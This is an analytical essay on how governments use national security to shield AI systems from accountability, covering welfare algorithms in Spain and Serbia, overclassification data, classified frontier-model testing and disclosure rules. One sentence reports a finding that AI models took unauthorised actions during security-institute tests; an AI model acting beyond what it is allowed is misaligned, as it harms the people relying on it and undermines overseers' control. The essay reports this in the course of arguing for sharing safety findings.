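*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two cases in which officials used national security to protect software that had little to do with it. One involved BOSCO, a program Spain introduced in 2017 to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society organisation, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused on national security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access.

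A 2021 Serbian law introduced automated decisions about welfare. After complaints, Serbia's equality commissioner asked to examine the algorithm, and the government refused, again citing national security. The refusal is more troubling than the Spanish one because the commissioner is a public official whose job is to investigate discrimination.

Neither government relied on the EU AI Act's exclusion, since the Spanish refusal predates the Act and Serbia is not an EU member. Both cases also involve access to software that people already knew about. If the governments had kept the programs' existence secret, Civio would not have known what to request, and the people who complained in Serbia might not have connected their treatment with an algorithm.

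Publication would only partly solve this problem. A traveller can learn from an inventory entry that an agency uses a tool, but not whether the tool flagged them. A flagged traveller needs an individual notice, or a judge or ombudsman with a security clearance who can examine the case. An agency may have good reason to refuse the notice, since it would also warn a real suspect. The entry still helps lawyers and journalists work out which decisions to question.

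### How much officials overclassify

Complaints about overclassification are almost as old as the modern US classification system, which dates from 1940. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023), testimony to a Senate committee, lists seven official studies between 1956 and 1997 that criticised excessive secrecy. One official under President Reagan estimated that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. A Pentagon official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. Both officials knew the system well, but their figures are guesses and differ widely.

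Measured figures are lower or harder to interpret. Government auditors sampled records that agencies had removed from public access at the National Archives, and found that 24% of the removals were clearly inappropriate and another 12% were questionable (Federation of American Scientists, *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*, 2006). This is probably the most useful figure, because the auditors judged whether the secrecy was justified. But the records were historical, so the result may not apply to a test that an agency ran last month.

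Other reviews mostly count procedural errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* reports that inspectors found discrepancies, such as faulty markings, in 70% of the Pentagon documents they reviewed. They had no generally accepted definition of overclassification to apply. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, found errors in 34% of 161 documents, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The most common error was a missing list of sources, and a document with that error may still need to be secret.

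ISOO also supports an appeals panel that decides whether agencies must release classified records. In fiscal year 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies' decisions on the other 7. That suggests agencies are too cautious, but people choose which refusals to appeal, so these documents may not be typical. Some were also very old, including a set about American involvement in Laos in 1961, and may have become harmless since an agency classified them.

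None of this evidence concerns AI in particular. It supports the claim that officials classify too much, but not any exact percentage. Goitein convincingly attributes the pattern to incentives, since officials face harsh penalties for releasing something sensitive but nobody has faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying a document. The same incentives presumably apply to an official deciding whether an AI test is secret.

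The rules may not help the official much, either. ISOO examined nine guides that tell staff what to classify, drawn from the Commerce and State departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader.

Secrecy is most harmful when officials use it to hide mistakes. Goitein cites a 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission about radiation experiments on people. In it, the commission ordered staff to classify documents that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. An agency could be similarly tempted to classify evidence that its AI had misidentified someone.

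### Mistakes that only insiders can find

Deeks doesn't accuse officials of bad faith, but she argues in Just Security that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that people with other perspectives help to counter both. According to Patel, Deeks's book describes two cases in which public criticism led security agencies to change their plans for AI.

The classified testing of frontier models is a current example of the danger. Mingyan (Iris) Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director controls both the standard for "covered" models and the decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process is responsible for catching errors. The officials the director must consult may catch some, but they are also part of the government.

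Closed reviews do sometimes correct agencies. ISOO's inspectors reported the faults in the classification guides to senior officials and proposed corrections. When someone inside the NSA challenged the agency's classification of some information, the appeals panel upheld the classification but ordered the agency to mark the material more precisely. An outsider could not have brought that challenge, because only someone with access to the information could have known there was anything to dispute.

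The claim that mistakes "stay uncorrected" in secret is therefore too strong. It is fairer to say that correction depends on whether a reviewer has access, expertise and some independence from the agency. The known successes may also make closed review look better than it is, since outsiders learn about a closed review only if someone publishes the result. ISOO publishes its findings, and the panel's declassification decisions are always public.

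Liu proposes review by people with security clearances. She would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities, and they depend for money on the Pentagon and other agencies rather than on the developers. That funding limits their independence, but their staff would at least not be checking a standard they had set themselves. Adding an assessor also takes time, which would give supporters of fast adoption some reason to object.

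### Safety failures that others never hear about

A failure that an intelligence agency finds in a model may affect everyone else who uses it. Suppose an agency discovers that a model tends to leave out names when it summarises long documents. A benefits department that uses the model to sort claims may be losing applicants' details in the same way. If the agency classifies the finding and tells no one, the department has to discover the fault itself, possibly after the fault has harmed people.

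The supplier may not know about the fault either. If it can't see the agency's prompts, as Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's, it has to rely on the customer to report a problem.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 lets agencies run joint tests and do security research with willing companies, and requires them to set up exchanges of data and models among themselves. But it doesn't require agencies to tell a supplier about a failure. It also gives other developers, academics and civilian agencies no way to learn from one, apart from security practices and test methods that may be published. A 2024 requirement to share safety test results with NIST would have helped, but NSPM-11 dropped it.

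Such losses have happened in other fields. Goitein cites a 1970 Pentagon task force, which concluded that it would be beneficial to cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. She also cites the 9/11 Commission, which found that excessive secrecy had kept agencies from sharing information before the attacks. Security agencies therefore have their own reasons to want findings shared.

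Secrecy already limits research on AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out rules on defence and national security, partly because governments often don't publish them and a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) predicts that as civilian advances become useful in war, governments may also restrict the movement of researchers, their work and AI services.

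Nobody can measure how much safety knowledge is missing. There may be fairly little missing about ordinary faults, because civilian customers use frontier models much more than spies do and will probably find most of those faults first. More is probably missing about failures that civilians rarely encounter, such as those in models with fewer safeguards or in agents that carry out cyberattacks. If British officials had classified the AI Security Institute's finding that models took unauthorised actions during its tests, other testers would have had less reason to check their own precautions.

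There is a good argument for delay, though, because a published weakness helps attackers until the developer fixes it, and some weaknesses in AI models may be very hard to fix. An agency could tell the supplier first, then other developers whose models might share the weakness, and publish a general description later. This would protect the details of the operation while giving others the information they need.

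### Scope exclusion or disclosure exemption?

The argument for exemption is meant to show that AI laws should not apply to national security at all (a scope exclusion), but most of the reasons given support only a narrower exemption. If a document would help an adversary, the agency has a reason to keep it secret but not to avoid writing it, so an exemption from disclosure would be enough.

One of the three customers of the developer described earlier is an intelligence agency, which uses the model to summarise intercepts and draft job advertisements. For the intercepts, the agency has good reason to hide the model's name, test results and weaknesses, and perhaps the use itself. It has no comparable reason to leave the summaries untested, since a bad summary could mislead its own analysts.

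The job advertisements don't fit any of the premises well. An adversary gains almost nothing from learning about them, listing them in an inventory wouldn't delay anything, and surveillance law and the law of armed conflict don't apply. A scope exclusion based on the institution still removes them from public view. Under a disclosure exemption, the agency would have to list them unless it could explain what harm that would cause.

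A disclosure exemption would also make the boundary between security and ordinary government less important. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University, who says that the line between civilian and military AI is becoming "increasingly blurred". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law made a similar point about policing, saying that developers won't distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat. A government that stretches the definition of national security escapes every duty in the law under a scope exclusion, but under a disclosure exemption it would escape only publication and would still have to do the tests.

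The speed argument supports more than secrecy, because in an emergency an agency may need to use a model before anyone can assess it. A temporary waiver, followed by an assessment, would cover this. A permanent exclusion goes much further, because it also covers systems an agency has used for years.

The case for a full exclusion is stronger in combat, where the law of armed conflict already governs the use of force and some civilian duties would make no sense, such as telling enemy soldiers that they are dealing with an AI system. A few programmes may also be too secret for even a classified record outside the agency, because a central register would attract spies. Parliament's intelligence committee could still receive a report on those programmes.

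A disclosure exemption has its own weakness because it relies on officials to decide what to withhold, and the evidence on overclassification shows that they tend to withhold too much. Appeals are also slow. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the US appeals panel has more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies missed their deadlines. The panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to decide all the waiting cases, although it closes many without a ruling and now plans to settle similar cases together.

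A law could reduce the need for appeals by setting a minimum that agencies must normally publish, such as each use of AI and its broad purpose. An agency would need outside approval to withhold even that. An intelligence agency would then routinely list its use of AI for job advertisements, but would have to justify leaving out its use of AI on intercepts.
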